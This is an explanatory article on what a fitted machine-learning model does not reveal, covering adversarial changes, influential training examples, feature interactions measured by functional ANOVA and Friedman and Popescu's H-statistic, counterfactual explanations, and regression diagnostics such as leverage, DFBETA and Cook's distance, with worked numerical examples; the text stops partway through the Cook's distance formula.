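# What a Trained Predictor Does Not Show: Adversarial Examples, Influential Training Data, Feature Interactions and Counterfactuals

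## What can be read from a fitted model, and what cannot

In machine learning, a predictive model is a function that takes the description of a case (a loan applicant, a photograph, a sentence) and returns a prediction about it. A computer fits the function to past cases with recorded outcomes, after which it does not change. Anyone who has a copy can run it on any input and print every number inside it. Neither those numbers nor the predictions show which tiny changes to an input would make the model err, which past cases produced a particular answer, which properties of the input jointly affect the prediction, or what change would have reversed a decision. Statisticians took up joint effects and influential cases in the twentieth century, when models had a handful of parameters. The other two questions became research subjects in the 2010s, with neural networks and automated decisions about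 people.

### How training produces a model

A feature is an input variable, such as income, a pixel or a word. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* describes the fitting algorithm, or learner, as a function that takes features and outcomes and returns a model. For a linear model or a neural network, the learner returns a set of numbers, called parameters, that complete a formula someone chose beforehand. The learner looks for parameters that give a small loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are.

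Google's *Linear regression*, a page from an introductory course, uses seven cars to fit a model that predicts miles per gallon as *w* × heaviness + *b*, with heaviness in thousands of pounds. Both parameters start at zero, so the model predicts zero miles per gallon for every car, and the loss, which is the average squared error, is 303.71. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and so the direction in which to change it. Here the slopes are about −119.7 for *w* and −34.3 for *b*, and the minus signs mean that raising either parameter lowers the loss. Raising each by a hundredth of the size of its slope, to 1.20 and 0.34, reduces the loss to about 170.8. Training repeats this step with new slopes until further steps hardly help. Google notes that the loss for linear models is convex, which means it is shaped like a single bowl, and the steps lead towards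 the bottom. Neural networks learn by the same kind of steps, but their loss is not guaranteed to have this shape.

The slopes change as *w* and *b* change, and the Hessian is the matrix of those rates of change. In the car example, raising *w* by one raises the slope for *w* by 26.7, while raising *b* by one raises the slope for *b* by 2. The bowl curves more sharply in one direction than in the other, so a single number cannot describe its curvature. With the gradient and the Hessian, a statistician can estimate how removing one car from the data would move the bottom of the bowl, without fitting the model again.

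We can also hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input features. This gradient measures how sensitive one prediction is to small changes in its input.

### A rule with nothing hidden

Suppose a lender fits a linear model to its past borrowers and ends up with this rule: approve a loan when

0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2 ≥ 0,

with income and debt in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 scores 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, a refusal. The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer switches, is the straight line income = 20 + 2 × debt.

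Much can be read directly from the fitted model. One more unit of income adds 0.1 to the score, whatever the debt. *Interpreting Regressors*, a set of course notes, gives the standard reading of such a coefficient in a regression as the difference in the average outcome associated with one more unit of a feature, with the other features held constant. O'Reilly's *Linear Regression* warns against reading this association as a cause. The effects of income and debt add up, so the two features don't interact in the model. If a refused applicant's score falls short by 1, ten more units of income (1 / 0.1) would reverse the refusal.

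The size of that change depends on how we measure distance between inputs. The refused applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 20, both in thousands of dollars. A second applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 20, and a third has 54 and 17. The second is nearer to the refused applicant by the number of features that differ (one against two), but the third is nearer by the sum of the differences (7 against 10) and by straight-line distance (5 against 10). If we record debt in dollars but keep income in thousands, the second applicant is nearer by all three measures.

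The three numbers in the rule do not show which past borrowers produced them. The coefficient of −0.2 on debt could come from small contributions by thousands of borrowers, or from a few heavy debtors who defaulted. The statistician Francis Anscombe illustrated this problem in 1973 with four small datasets. In *The Anscombe Datasets*, Rodríguez fits a line to each and gets y = 3 + 0.5x every time, to within rounding. In one dataset, the points scatter around the line in the usual way. In another, a single observation out of eleven determines the slope, which could not be estimated without it because the other ten points share the same x. For models trained by gradient steps, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) goes further and argues that two datasets with no example in common can lead to the same parameters, up to small numerical error.

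### What a larger model hides

A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of questions about a case's features, and a tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed curve to it and sends the result to the next layer. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the curve turns a raw value of −2.0 into roughly 0.12. All the weights can still be printed, but none of them corresponds to the 0.1 for income, because the effect of one more unit of income now depends on the applicant's other features and on the income itself.

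Four predictions are enough to show the difficulty. In an example from *Feature Interaction*, another textbook chapter, a model values a small house in a bad location at 150,000. A good location adds 50,000 to a small house, and a bigger size adds 100,000 in a bad location. If the two effects simply added up, a big house in a good location would be valued at 300,000, but the model predicts 400,000. The extra 100,000 is the interaction between size and location. With two yes/no features, subtraction is enough to find it. Fifty such features would need a table of about a quadrillion rows, so practical methods average predictions over a dataset instead, which requires choosing what to average over.

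Finding the smallest change that flips a decision also gets harder as one moves from linear rules and single trees to neural networks. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves results about the problem of deciding whether changing at most *k* yes/no features can switch a model's output. For a linear rule, one can rank the features by how far flipping each would push the score towards the other side, flip the top *k*, and check whether the output changes. For a single tree, one can work upwards from the leaves, recording at each branching the fewest flips that would change the result. For neural networks, even those with only a few layers, the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. This is a worst-case result, and approximate searches can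 still do well on actual networks, but they don't guarantee that no smaller change exists.

Whether a linear rule is easier to read than a decision tree depends on the question. The smallest set of features that settles a decision by itself is easy to find in a linear rule and NP-complete to find in a tree. Barceló and colleagues also asked how many inputs a model accepts once some features have fixed values, and counting these exactly is intractable for linear rules but easy for single trees. Combining models adds further difficulty, according to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), because explaining an ensemble stays intractable even when every member is of constant size. Explaining an ensemble of a few trees remains tractable, but explaining an ensemble of linear rules is intractable even when the number of rules is fixed.

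Small harmful changes become hard to see for the same reason. Under the loan rule, a tiny change can flip the decision only for applicants near the line, and the score shows how near they are. A network's boundary has no comparably simple formula, so a photograph may lie very close to it without any sign of this in the weights. Whether a flip is harmful also depends on whether the correct answer has stayed the same, and no model's parameters contain that information.

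### Four questions and what each varies

| Question | What varies | What stays fixed | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tiny changes make the model err? | The input, within a size limit | The model and the correct answer | An altered input that fools the model, or the share of inputs on which no attack succeeded |
| Which training examples produced this prediction? | The training set | The learning procedure and the input in question | A score for each training example |
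| Which features act jointly? | Several features, separately and together | The model | The part of the prediction that separate effects do not add up to |
| What change would have altered the decision? | The input, towards a desired outcome | The model | The change itself, stated for the person concerned |

Each row of the table is a "what if" question about inputs that nobody submitted or training sets that nobody used. A fitted model and its prediction show only what happened with one training set and one input. One can test other inputs by running the model again, though there are far too many to try them all. Running it again doesn't show the effect of a different training set, because that would have produced a different model.

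*MAGIC* (2025) states the training-set question formally. Let **w** be a list of weights, one for each training example, where a weight of zero removes the example. Let *A* be the learning procedure with all its settings fixed, and let φ be a measurement on the finished model, such as its loss on one test input. Then *f*(**w**) = φ(*A*(**w**)) is the value of that measurement after training on the reweighted data. Evaluating *f* takes a whole training run. A data attribution method approximates *f* with an explicit function that estimates the result without that run.

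The methods are more alike than their separate literatures suggest. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort techniques for scoring features, training data and a network's internal components, and find that all three groups use removing or altering something, taking gradients, and fitting a linear approximation. Removing one item at a time misses the items' combined effects, whether they are training examples or features. Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are especially close. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes them side by side, since both rely on a minimal change of input that flips the output. The same search can produce either one, although a counterfactual explanation serves as advice and an adversarial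 example as an attack.

### Three senses of "counterfactual"

*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) defines a counterfactual as a statement about what would be the case if something were different. Researchers disagree about what that something is.

Many counterfactual explanations change the input to a fixed model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes finding the "closest possible world" in which the model returns a different score, and leaves the measure of closeness to depend on the circumstances of the case. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a refused applicant who would have received the loan if their income had been $10,000 higher. Such a statement is always true of the model, because it comes from the model's prediction on the changed input. In this example, it also happens to be true of the applicant.

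It may still be poor advice. Suppose the better-paid job requires a car, and the applicant borrows 5 to buy it. Income rises to 60, debt rises to 25, and the score is 6 − 5 − 2 = −1, the same as before. The question is now about changing a cause in the world, where a change in one feature can change others. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) makes the general point that, without causal assumptions beyond the model, we cannot treat an input that differs in one feature as the result of acting on that feature alone. The relations inside the model also show why people get loans, not why they default. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) calls this difference "subtle, but decisive".

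Answering the causal question requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes and unobserved background factors. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) distinguishes two ways to use one. For an interventional counterfactual, we override the equation for income and set income to 60. For a backtracking counterfactual, we keep every equation and work out what background would have led to an income of 60. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which deals with systems that simulate the consequences of actions, adopts the interventional approach of replaying the same world with only the decision changed, because if the background also changes, the comparison no longer isolates the decision's effect.

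The remaining kind of counterfactual changes the training set and leaves the applicant and the world as they are. Would the lender have approved this loan if one particular defaulter had never been in its records? The answer may be yes, but the applicant can't act on it. *Influential Instances* makes this comparison between deleting training data and asking a counterfactual question.

### What a test needs

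All of these methods return an answer even when it is wrong, and a wrong answer may look plausible. A ranking of the ten most influential training examples looks much the same if the scores behind it are noise. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which gradient-based feature scores contradicted one another and sometimes did no better than random baselines. Testing a method therefore requires a ground truth obtained independently of it.

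The obvious way to measure a training example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for each of a thousand examples would take nearly three years if the model takes a day to train, according to *Influential Instances*. The same chapter reports that the estimates Koh and Liang published in 2017 came close to the results of retraining in some examples, with no guarantee that they will elsewhere. For joint effects, a tester can build a function with a known interaction, like the one for house prices, and check that the method returns 100,000. This is a fair test of the method, but it doesn't show how the method behaves on a model whose interactions were not built in deliberately.

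We can easily check whether a change to the input flips the decision by running the model on the changed input. Finding out whether a smaller change would also flip it takes an exact search. For an adversarial example, someone must also confirm, without consulting the model, that the correct answer hasn't changed. Finding out whether advice based on a counterfactual works for an applicant requires evidence about applicants rather than about the model.

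Zhang and colleagues consider comparison with the actual effect of removing training data a more rigorous evaluation, but acknowledge that it often takes too much computation to be practical. The alternatives are testing on a downstream task, such as finding mislabelled examples, and human judgement. Results on one task may not carry over to others, and human judgements are slow to collect and can be biased.

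## Feature interactions: from variance decomposition to the H-statistic, 1948 to 2008

In the house-price example, the interaction between size and location was 100,000 when measured from a small house in a bad location. Measured from the average of the four predictions, it is plus or minus 25,000, depending on the house. Both figures are correct. Statisticians have worked since the 1940s on how to split a function into separate and joint effects, and the answer always depends on the starting point.

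### Splitting a function into parts

With two features, the split has four terms:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂)

Here *f*₀ is a constant, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the separate effects of the two features (called main effects), and *f*₁₂ is the interaction, which is what remains after subtracting the other three terms. With more features there is a term for every group of them, so ten features give 1,024 terms, including the constant. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding used a decomposition of this kind in 1948 to study how averages computed from random samples vary. For prediction functions, it is usually called functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance that statisticians had long used for experiments.

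The equation alone doesn't determine its terms. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that one can move effects freely between the main effects and the interactions without changing any prediction. Two models can therefore look contradictory and still be the same function. The two splits below both produce the four predictions in the house-price table, in thousands: 400 (good location, big), 200 (good, small), 250 (bad, big) and 150 (bad, small).

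| Term | Starting from a small house in a bad location | Starting from the average of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 150 | 250 |
| Location | +50 if good, 0 if bad | +50 if good, −50 if bad |
| Size | +100 if big, 0 if small | +75 if big, −75 if small |
| Interaction | +100 if good and big, otherwise 0 | +25 if good and big or bad and small, otherwise −25 |

Both columns reproduce all four predictions. For the big house in a good location, the second column gives 250 + 50 + 75 + 25 = 400.

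The second column follows the standard rule that every term must average to zero over each of its own features. When the features are independent, this rule leaves only one possible split. Averaging both sides of the equation over both features removes every term except *f*₀, so *f*₀ must be the average prediction. Averaging over *x*₂ with *x*₁ held fixed removes *f*₂ and *f*₁₂, so *f*₁(*x*₁) must be the average prediction at that value of *x*₁, minus *f*₀. The interaction is what remains. The second step requires independence so that fixing *x*₁ does not change which values of *x*₂ we average over.

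The terms are then also uncorrelated, so their variances add. In the house example, location contributes 2,500 (in squared thousands), size 5,625 and the interaction 625, for a total of 8,750. In the early 1990s the mathematician Ilya Sobol' proposed dividing each of these variances by the total. The resulting Sobol' indices are about 29% for location, 64% for size and 7% for the interaction.

The size of the interaction depends on what it is measured from. It is 100,000 in the first split and 25,000 in the second, although in both a bigger size adds 200,000 in a good location and 100,000 in a bad one. The first split puts the whole 100,000 difference into one cell of the table, while the second spreads it evenly over four. The mix of houses also matters. Suppose nine houses in ten are big and, independently, nine in ten are in a good location. The model's four predictions stay the same,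 but the interaction now accounts for less than 2% of the variance. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that one has to specify the data distribution before interpreting a model's terms.

### Averaging over the data

A practical way to get these averages from any model came from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, a paper that also introduced a widely used way of building tree ensembles. To find the partial dependence of a prediction on income at a value of 50, copy the dataset, set everyone's income to 50, leave all other features alone, and average the model's predictions. Repeating this for other incomes gives a curve. In symbols,

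PD_S(*x*_S) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*x*_S, *x*_{i,C}),

where *S* is the set of chosen features, *C* is the set of all the others, and the sum runs over the *n* cases in the data. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, note that a curve with *k* points takes *k* passes through the data, and that nine well-chosen points (the deciles) are often enough for a quick approximation.

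Partial dependence supplies the terms of the functional ANOVA. Subtracting the average prediction from the curve for one feature gives its main effect. Subtracting the average and both main effects from the two-feature surface gives the interaction. Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, show that for a model containing β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₁₂*x*₁*x*₂, the slope of the main effect of *x*₁ is β₁ + β₁₂*x̄*₂, where *x̄*₂ is the average of *x*₂. The main effect therefore includes part of what a regression table lists as the interaction, and how much depends on the average of *x*₂.

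The remaining problem is the number of terms. In 2004 the statistician Giles Hooker published a method that searches a fitted model for groups of features that interact. According to *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022), the method can detect interactions among any number of features and draws them as a network, but the network doesn't show how strong they are. Such a search doesn't have to examine every group. If no term in the model contains both income and debt, the search can skip every larger group that contains both, such as income, debt and age.

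### The H-statistic

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu turned partial dependence into a measure of strength. Two features interact, by the definition that Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give, if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Without an interaction, the two-feature partial dependence is the sum of the two single-feature ones, once all of them have been shifted to average zero. The H-statistic measures how far this fails:

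*H*²_{jk} = Σᵢ [PD_{jk} − PD_j − PD_k]² / Σᵢ PD_{jk}²

with every partial dependence taken at the feature values of case *i*. It gives the share of the variance of the joint effect that the separate effects don't capture.

In the house example, the bracket is 25 or −25 in each of the four cells, so the numerator is 4 × 625 = 2,500. The centred predictions are 150, −50, 0 and −100, whose squares add up to 35,000. *H*² is 2,500/35,000, or about 0.07, which is the Sobol' index of the interaction again. (*H* itself is about 0.27, and since some authors plot *H* and others *H*², it is worth checking which one a chart uses.)

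Exclusive-or is the opposite extreme. Suppose a model has two yes/no features, with all four combinations equally likely, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is "yes" and 0 otherwise. If the first feature is set to "yes" for every case, half the cases get a 1, and the same happens if it is set to "no". The second feature behaves the same way, so both partial dependence plots are flat at 0.5. Someone who looked only at these plots would conclude that neither feature matters, although together they completely determine the answer. After centring, both single-feature terms are zero, so the numerator equals the denominator and *H* = 1.

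Friedman and Popescu also define a statistic for whether a feature interacts with anything at all. It compares the whole prediction with the sum of two parts, the partial dependence on feature *j* and the partial dependence on all the other features together:

*H*²_j = Σᵢ [*f* − PD_j − PD_{−j}]² / Σᵢ *f*²

A third version, for three features, removes everything that single features and pairs can explain and measures the rest. The suggested order is to find features with a high overall value, then find the features they interact with, and then check whether a feature that interacts with two others does so with each separately or with both at once.

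Friedman and Popescu tested this on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. Three of these interacted as a group, two interacted as a pair, and three had separate effects. Their model was a rule ensemble, a weighted sum of simple rules and straight-line terms. The overall statistic identified the five interacting features and gave no evidence of interactions for the next five they plotted. The later steps identified the group of three and the pair. Including interactions also reduced the model's error in estimating the true function from 0.43 to 0.18.

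Looking for interactions directly in the rules is unreliable, because a rule that mentions two features need not involve an interaction. For example, one rule could add 10 to the price of big houses in good locations and another could add 10 to the price of big houses in bad locations. Together they add 10 to the price of big houses, regardless of location. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) warns that a rule with several features may also reflect only the main effects of correlated features.

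The statistic takes a lot of computation. For a pair of features, each of *n* cases needs three partial dependence values, each an average of *n* predictions, so the total is 3*n*² calls to the model. The overall statistic needs about 2*n*². (The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* gives these two counts the other way round, but the formulas imply this order.) With 1,000 cases, one pair takes three million predictions, and testing all 1,225 pairs among fifty features takes more than a billion, even if we compute each single-feature curve only once. The usual remedy is to use a random sample of the cases. The result then varies from run to run, so *Feature Interaction* recommends repeating the calculation a few times. The running time also depends on the model and the software. The software group ModelOriented reports that its hstats package took two seconds on a laptop for a tree ensemble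 with six features, and adds that a random forest will take much longer.

### When a strong interaction hardly matters

*H* measures the interaction relative to the joint effect of the same two features, so it can be large even when both are tiny. Suppose our house-price model also uses the colour of the front door and the type of fence. Each shifts the prediction by 1,000 up or down, and so does their interaction. Then *H*² is 1/3, compared with 0.07 for size and location, although the interaction between door and fence is 25 times smaller in money.

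Ranking feature pairs by *H* can be misleading. Greenwell and colleagues simulated 500 cases with ten features, of which five affected the outcome and only one pair interacted. They fitted a tree ensemble and computed *H* for the pairs. The two highest values went to pairs of features that had no effect on the outcome, and *H* didn't seem to detect the true interaction. A small denominator would explain this, because when a model has fitted only a little noise from two features, their combined effect is small and interaction can easily make up most of it.

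Greenwell and colleagues instead measure how much one feature's partial dependence curve flattens or steepens as the other feature changes. Their measure ranked the true pair first, but Herbinger and colleagues show that it also depends on the main effects. In their simulations, cutting one feature's main effect to a tenth of its size raised its *H* with a partner and lowered the measure of Greenwell and colleagues, even though the interaction had not changed. In another simulation, *H* was close to 1 for two pairs, although one interaction was twice as strong as the other.

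A simple response is to leave out the denominator. The square root of the average squared gap is in the same units as the prediction, so size and location score 25,000, and the door and the fence score 1,000. Friedman and Popescu had already suggested a similar change in 2008, dividing by the variance of the whole model instead of the variance of the pair's joint effect. They kept the original version for readers who also want to find interactions that are real but minor. The small denominator is therefore a defect if we want to know how much an interaction matters, but not if we only want to know whether it exists. For ranking interactions, the unnormalised version is safer.

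### Correlated features

Partial dependence combines each chosen value of a feature with the other features of every row in the data, whether or not the combination could occur. If we set the living area to 300 square metres for every house, some of the averaged predictions are for one-room houses of that size. The training data contain no such houses, so the model's predictions for them were never checked during training.

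In an extreme case, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and always agree in the data. The model returns their squared difference, so it predicts 0 for every actual case, but the partial dependence on the first feature is 5/3 at −1, 2/3 at 0 and 5/3 at 1. This curve comes entirely from combinations that never occur. If the two features agree almost always rather than always, the denominator of *H*² is close to zero while the numerator is not, and *H* rises far above 1. Values above 1 also occur in practice, and ModelOriented attributes them to this kind of extrapolation.

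We can't correct for this by discounting high values, because correlation can also lower *H*. When Herbinger and colleagues set the correlation between two interacting features to about 0.9, that pair had a lower *H* than an equally strong interaction between uncorrelated features.

A deeper difficulty lies in the data more than in the statistic. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are nearly equal throughout the data, then *x*₁² and *x*₁*x*₂ are nearly equal too. One model may learn the first, which has no interaction, and another the second, which is pure interaction when both features are centred on zero. Their predictions on the data will hardly differ. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious when they are present in the model but not in the relationship it is meant to capture. For models built from trees, they suggest favouring features that a tree has already used. When the training algorithm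 chooses the tree's next split, it multiplies the benefit of splitting on one of those features by a factor greater than 1. A new feature correlated with one of them is then chosen only if it improves the fit enough to overcome this advantage. The factor should be as large as possible without making predictions worse.

Hooker responded in 2007 by changing how the prediction is split. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes his version as finding the terms by solving an optimisation problem under a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. This requires an interaction term to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features, so anything that income alone or debt alone could explain must go into their main effects. The main effects may be correlated with each other, so the variances don't add up as neatly as they do for independent features.

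The split is again unique under fairly mild conditions. One set of conditions, in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023), rules out any feature that is an exact function of others. That excludes the two features that always agree, where it is impossible to tell which one is responsible. Welchowski and Edelmann note that Hooker's version requires solving a system of equations, which takes even more computation than the ordinary split and in practice limits it to interactions among few features.

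### From strength to shape

Finding out whether a house's size matters more in good locations or in bad ones requires a plot of the two-feature partial dependence, because a value of 0.07 gives only the strength of the interaction. In an example from ModelOriented, a tree ensemble predicts the logarithm of house prices from about 14,000 sales in Miami. Main effects leave about 10% of the variability in its predictions unexplained, and the age of a house and its distance from the ocean both have high overall interaction strength. The plots show that the effect of age gets weaker closer to the ocean.

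Two-way plots require choosing a pair of features first, and a feature may interact with several others. One can instead draw a separate curve for each case by varying one feature and holding the case's other features fixed. Partial dependence is the average of these curves. If the curves are all parallel, the feature has no interactions. If they are not, the average may not match the curve for any case. Herbinger and colleagues give a simulated example in which *x*₂ has a slope of 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on the values of *x*₁ and *x*₃. The four groups are about equally common, so the average slope is about 4, although no case has that slope.

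Their method, REPID, sorts the cases into groups with similar curves. It first shifts each curve to average zero, so that only its shape counts. It then tries every way of dividing the cases in two by the value of some other feature (say, *x*₃ = 0 against *x*₃ = 1) and keeps the division that makes the curves within each group most alike. It repeats this within each group until further divisions bring little improvement. The average curve within each final group is a regional effect plot. In the simulated example, REPID divided the cases first by *x*₃ and then by *x*₁, the two features that interact with *x*₂. The four resulting plots accounted for 97.5% of the variation between the individual curves.

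Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on data about 891 *Titanic* passengers to predict survival. The ordinary partial dependence plot for age falls until 20 and then flattens. The regional plots separate passengers by sex, class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply between birth and age 20 to 30. For women who paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class, the predicted chance stays high at every age. These groups account for only 64% of the variation between individual curves, so the regional plots still average over real differences.

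Each division also gives a measure of interaction strength: how much it reduces the variation between the curves. Unlike *H*, this measure doesn't depend on main effects or on correlation between the feature of interest and the others. Correlation among those other features can still distort it, and trees of this kind are known to be unstable. Herbinger (2023), in *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning*, attributes differences between individual curves to either interactions or extrapolation into regions with little data, and a group that results from extrapolation is not a finding about the features. Regional plots and *H* summarise many cases, whereas later scores based on Shapley values divide up a single prediction.

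### Is the interaction real?

*H* is almost never exactly zero for a fitted model, because training picks up some noise. Friedman and Popescu therefore compare *H* with the values it takes when the data contain no interactions. They fit a model with only main effects, shuffle its errors among the cases, and add them back to its predictions. This gives an artificial dataset with the same features and similar noise but no true interactions. They train a full model on it, compute *H*, and repeat (ten times in their simulation). The original *H* is evidence of an interaction only if it is clearly higher than these values.

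*Feature Interaction* leaves this test out because, it says, the test requires removing the interaction from the model, which is impossible for some types of model. It also states that no available test works for every model. The first point is too strict. Friedman and Popescu write that their approach applies to black-box models as long as the main-effects model can be estimated somehow, and that other techniques can do this. The test does require the training procedure and enough computing time to run it repeatedly, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it.

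The second point no longer holds. In 2024 Welchowski and Edelmann published a test that needs only a model's predictions and a set of test cases, with no retraining. It compares the model's prediction *f* with *g*, a sum of partial dependences that leaves out the suspected interactions. If there are no such interactions, *f* and *g* have the same variance. The difference between the two variances equals the covariance of *f* + *g* and *f* − *g*, and a covariance is an average of one product per case. The test divides this average by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

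In simulations with linear models and five features, Welchowski and Edelmann found that the test kept false alarms to the intended 5%, even with correlated features. With little or no correlation, it detected true interactions about 80% of the time with at most 200 cases. They acknowledge that the test is unnecessary for linear models, where ordinary methods suffice. They also ran simulations with a random forest, where it is harder to control which interactions are present. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the estimates of *f* and *g* converge quickly enough, which generally requires a training set much larger than the test set.

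The test had less power when features were more numerous or more strongly correlated, which is when one would most want to use it. With a single true interaction among 30 weakly correlated features, or among 20 more strongly correlated ones, about a quarter of the simulated results fell on the wrong side of zero, even with 1,000 cases. A non-significant result on a dataset with many features is thus poor evidence that the features don't interact.

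Another approach tests whether an interaction helps to predict the outcome. In 2008, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, proposed training one model without restrictions and another that may not use the interaction, then comparing their performance. Welchowski and Edelmann offer a variant that needs less computation and compares the errors of *f* and *g* on the test cases. Both methods use the recorded outcomes, which *H* does not use. An interaction that a model has learned from noise can produce a high *H*, but it shouldn't improve predictions on new cases.

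## Influential observations in regression, 1974 to 1982

Interaction tests take the training data as given. In the 1970s, statisticians studied how much a regression depends on single rows of its data, and they found how to calculate this exactly without refitting the model. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) explains why this dependence matters. A few cases can dominate a least squares fit (one that minimises the sum of squared errors), and the model may then reflect their peculiarities more accurately than the overall relationship between the variables.

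### Five points and two lines

In a data set of five points with x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and y = 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, the first four points lie on the line y = x. The averages are 4 for x and 2.8 for y. The slope of the regression line is the sum of the products of each point's deviations from the two averages (14), divided by the sum of the squared deviations of x (50). The slope is therefore 0.28, and the intercept is 2.8 − 0.28 × 4 = 1.68. Without the last point, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.

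| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Studentised residual | Slope without this point | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.96 | −0.96 | 0.38 | −1.24 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.24 | −0.24 | 0.28 | −0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.52 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.80 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.48 | −0.48 | 0.92 | −1.73 | 1.00 | 17.25 |

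A residual is the observed value minus the fitted value. The largest residual is 1.20, at x = 4, but deleting that point doesn't change the slope, because 4 is the average of x. Deleting the last point more than triples the slope, even though its residual is only −0.48, smaller in size than two of the others.

"Outlier" is an ambiguous name for such a point. *Influential Instances* defines an outlier as a case far from all the others, like a newborn weighing 5 kg, and an influential instance as one whose removal considerably changes the model. The lecture slides *Unusual and Influential Data* define an outlier in regression as a case whose response is unusual given its x. The last point is clearly an outlier in the sense of being far from the others. Whether it is an outlier in the regression sense depends on the line, since the point lies 0.48 below the line fitted to all five points and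 6 below the line fitted to the other four. If its y were 10 instead of 4, it would be just as far from the others in x, but deleting it would not change the line.

Leverage explains why the residual is so small. It is the amount by which the fitted value at a point rises when that point's own y rises by one. For a straight line,

*h*ᵢ = 1/*n* + (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / Σⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)²,

which for the last point is 1/5 + 36/50 = 0.92. The formula contains no y. Wherever we move the point vertically, the line follows it 92% of the way, so only 8% of the move shows up in the residual.

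### The exact effect of deletion

Let *ŷ*ᵢ be the fitted value at point *i*, *e*ᵢ its residual, and *ỹ*ᵢ the value that the line fitted without the point predicts there. Now suppose we keep the point but move it vertically to *ỹ*ᵢ. The best line for the other points passes through it, so that line is also the best one for all *n* points. Moving the response from *y*ᵢ to *ỹ*ᵢ therefore has the same effect on the line as deleting the point. By the definition of leverage, the move changes the fitted value by *h*ᵢ times its length:

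*ỹ*ᵢ = *ŷ*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ(*ỹ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ).

Subtracting both sides from *y*ᵢ and rearranging gives

*y*ᵢ − *ỹ*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ / (1 − *h*ᵢ).

For the last point this is −0.48 / 0.08 = −6, so the line through the others predicts 10 where the data have 4.

The same argument gives the coefficients. Let **X** be the matrix with one row **x**ᵢ per case, including a 1 for the intercept. The least squares coefficients are **β̂** = (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**y**, so changing *y*ᵢ by some amount changes them by (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**x**ᵢ times that amount. The move from *y*ᵢ to *ỹ*ᵢ is −*e*ᵢ/(1 − *h*ᵢ), and therefore

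**β̂** − **β̂**₍₋ᵢ₎ = (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**x**ᵢ *e*ᵢ / (1 − *h*ᵢ).

The left-hand side, called DFBETA, contains one number for each coefficient. In the example, the slope entry of (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**x**ᵢ is 6/50 = 0.12, and 0.12 × (−6) = −0.72, which is 0.28 − 1. The intercept entry is −0.28, and −0.28 × (−6) = 1.68.

Cook's *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977) derives this formula from a matrix identity for the inverse of **X**ᵀ**X** after one row of **X** is removed. The right-hand side uses only quantities from the fit to the full data. *Influential Instances* presents DFBETA as requiring a new fit for every deleted case, which is true of most models but not of linear regression. In that chapter's example, a random forest predicts the sex of penguins from 222 training cases, and measuring every case's influence took 222 retrainings. A forest has no coefficients,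 so the comparison has to use predictions. Deleting the most influential penguin changed the predicted probabilities by 1.2 percentage points on average.

The formula is undefined when an observation's leverage is exactly 1, because it would require dividing by zero. This happens in one of Anscombe's datasets, where a single observation determines the slope by itself.

### Cook's distance

Since DFBETA has one entry per coefficient, in different units, it doesn't directly rank the cases. Cook's distance combines the changes into a single number:

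*D*ᵢ = Σⱼ(*ŷ*ⱼ − *ŷ*ⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎)² / (*p s*²).

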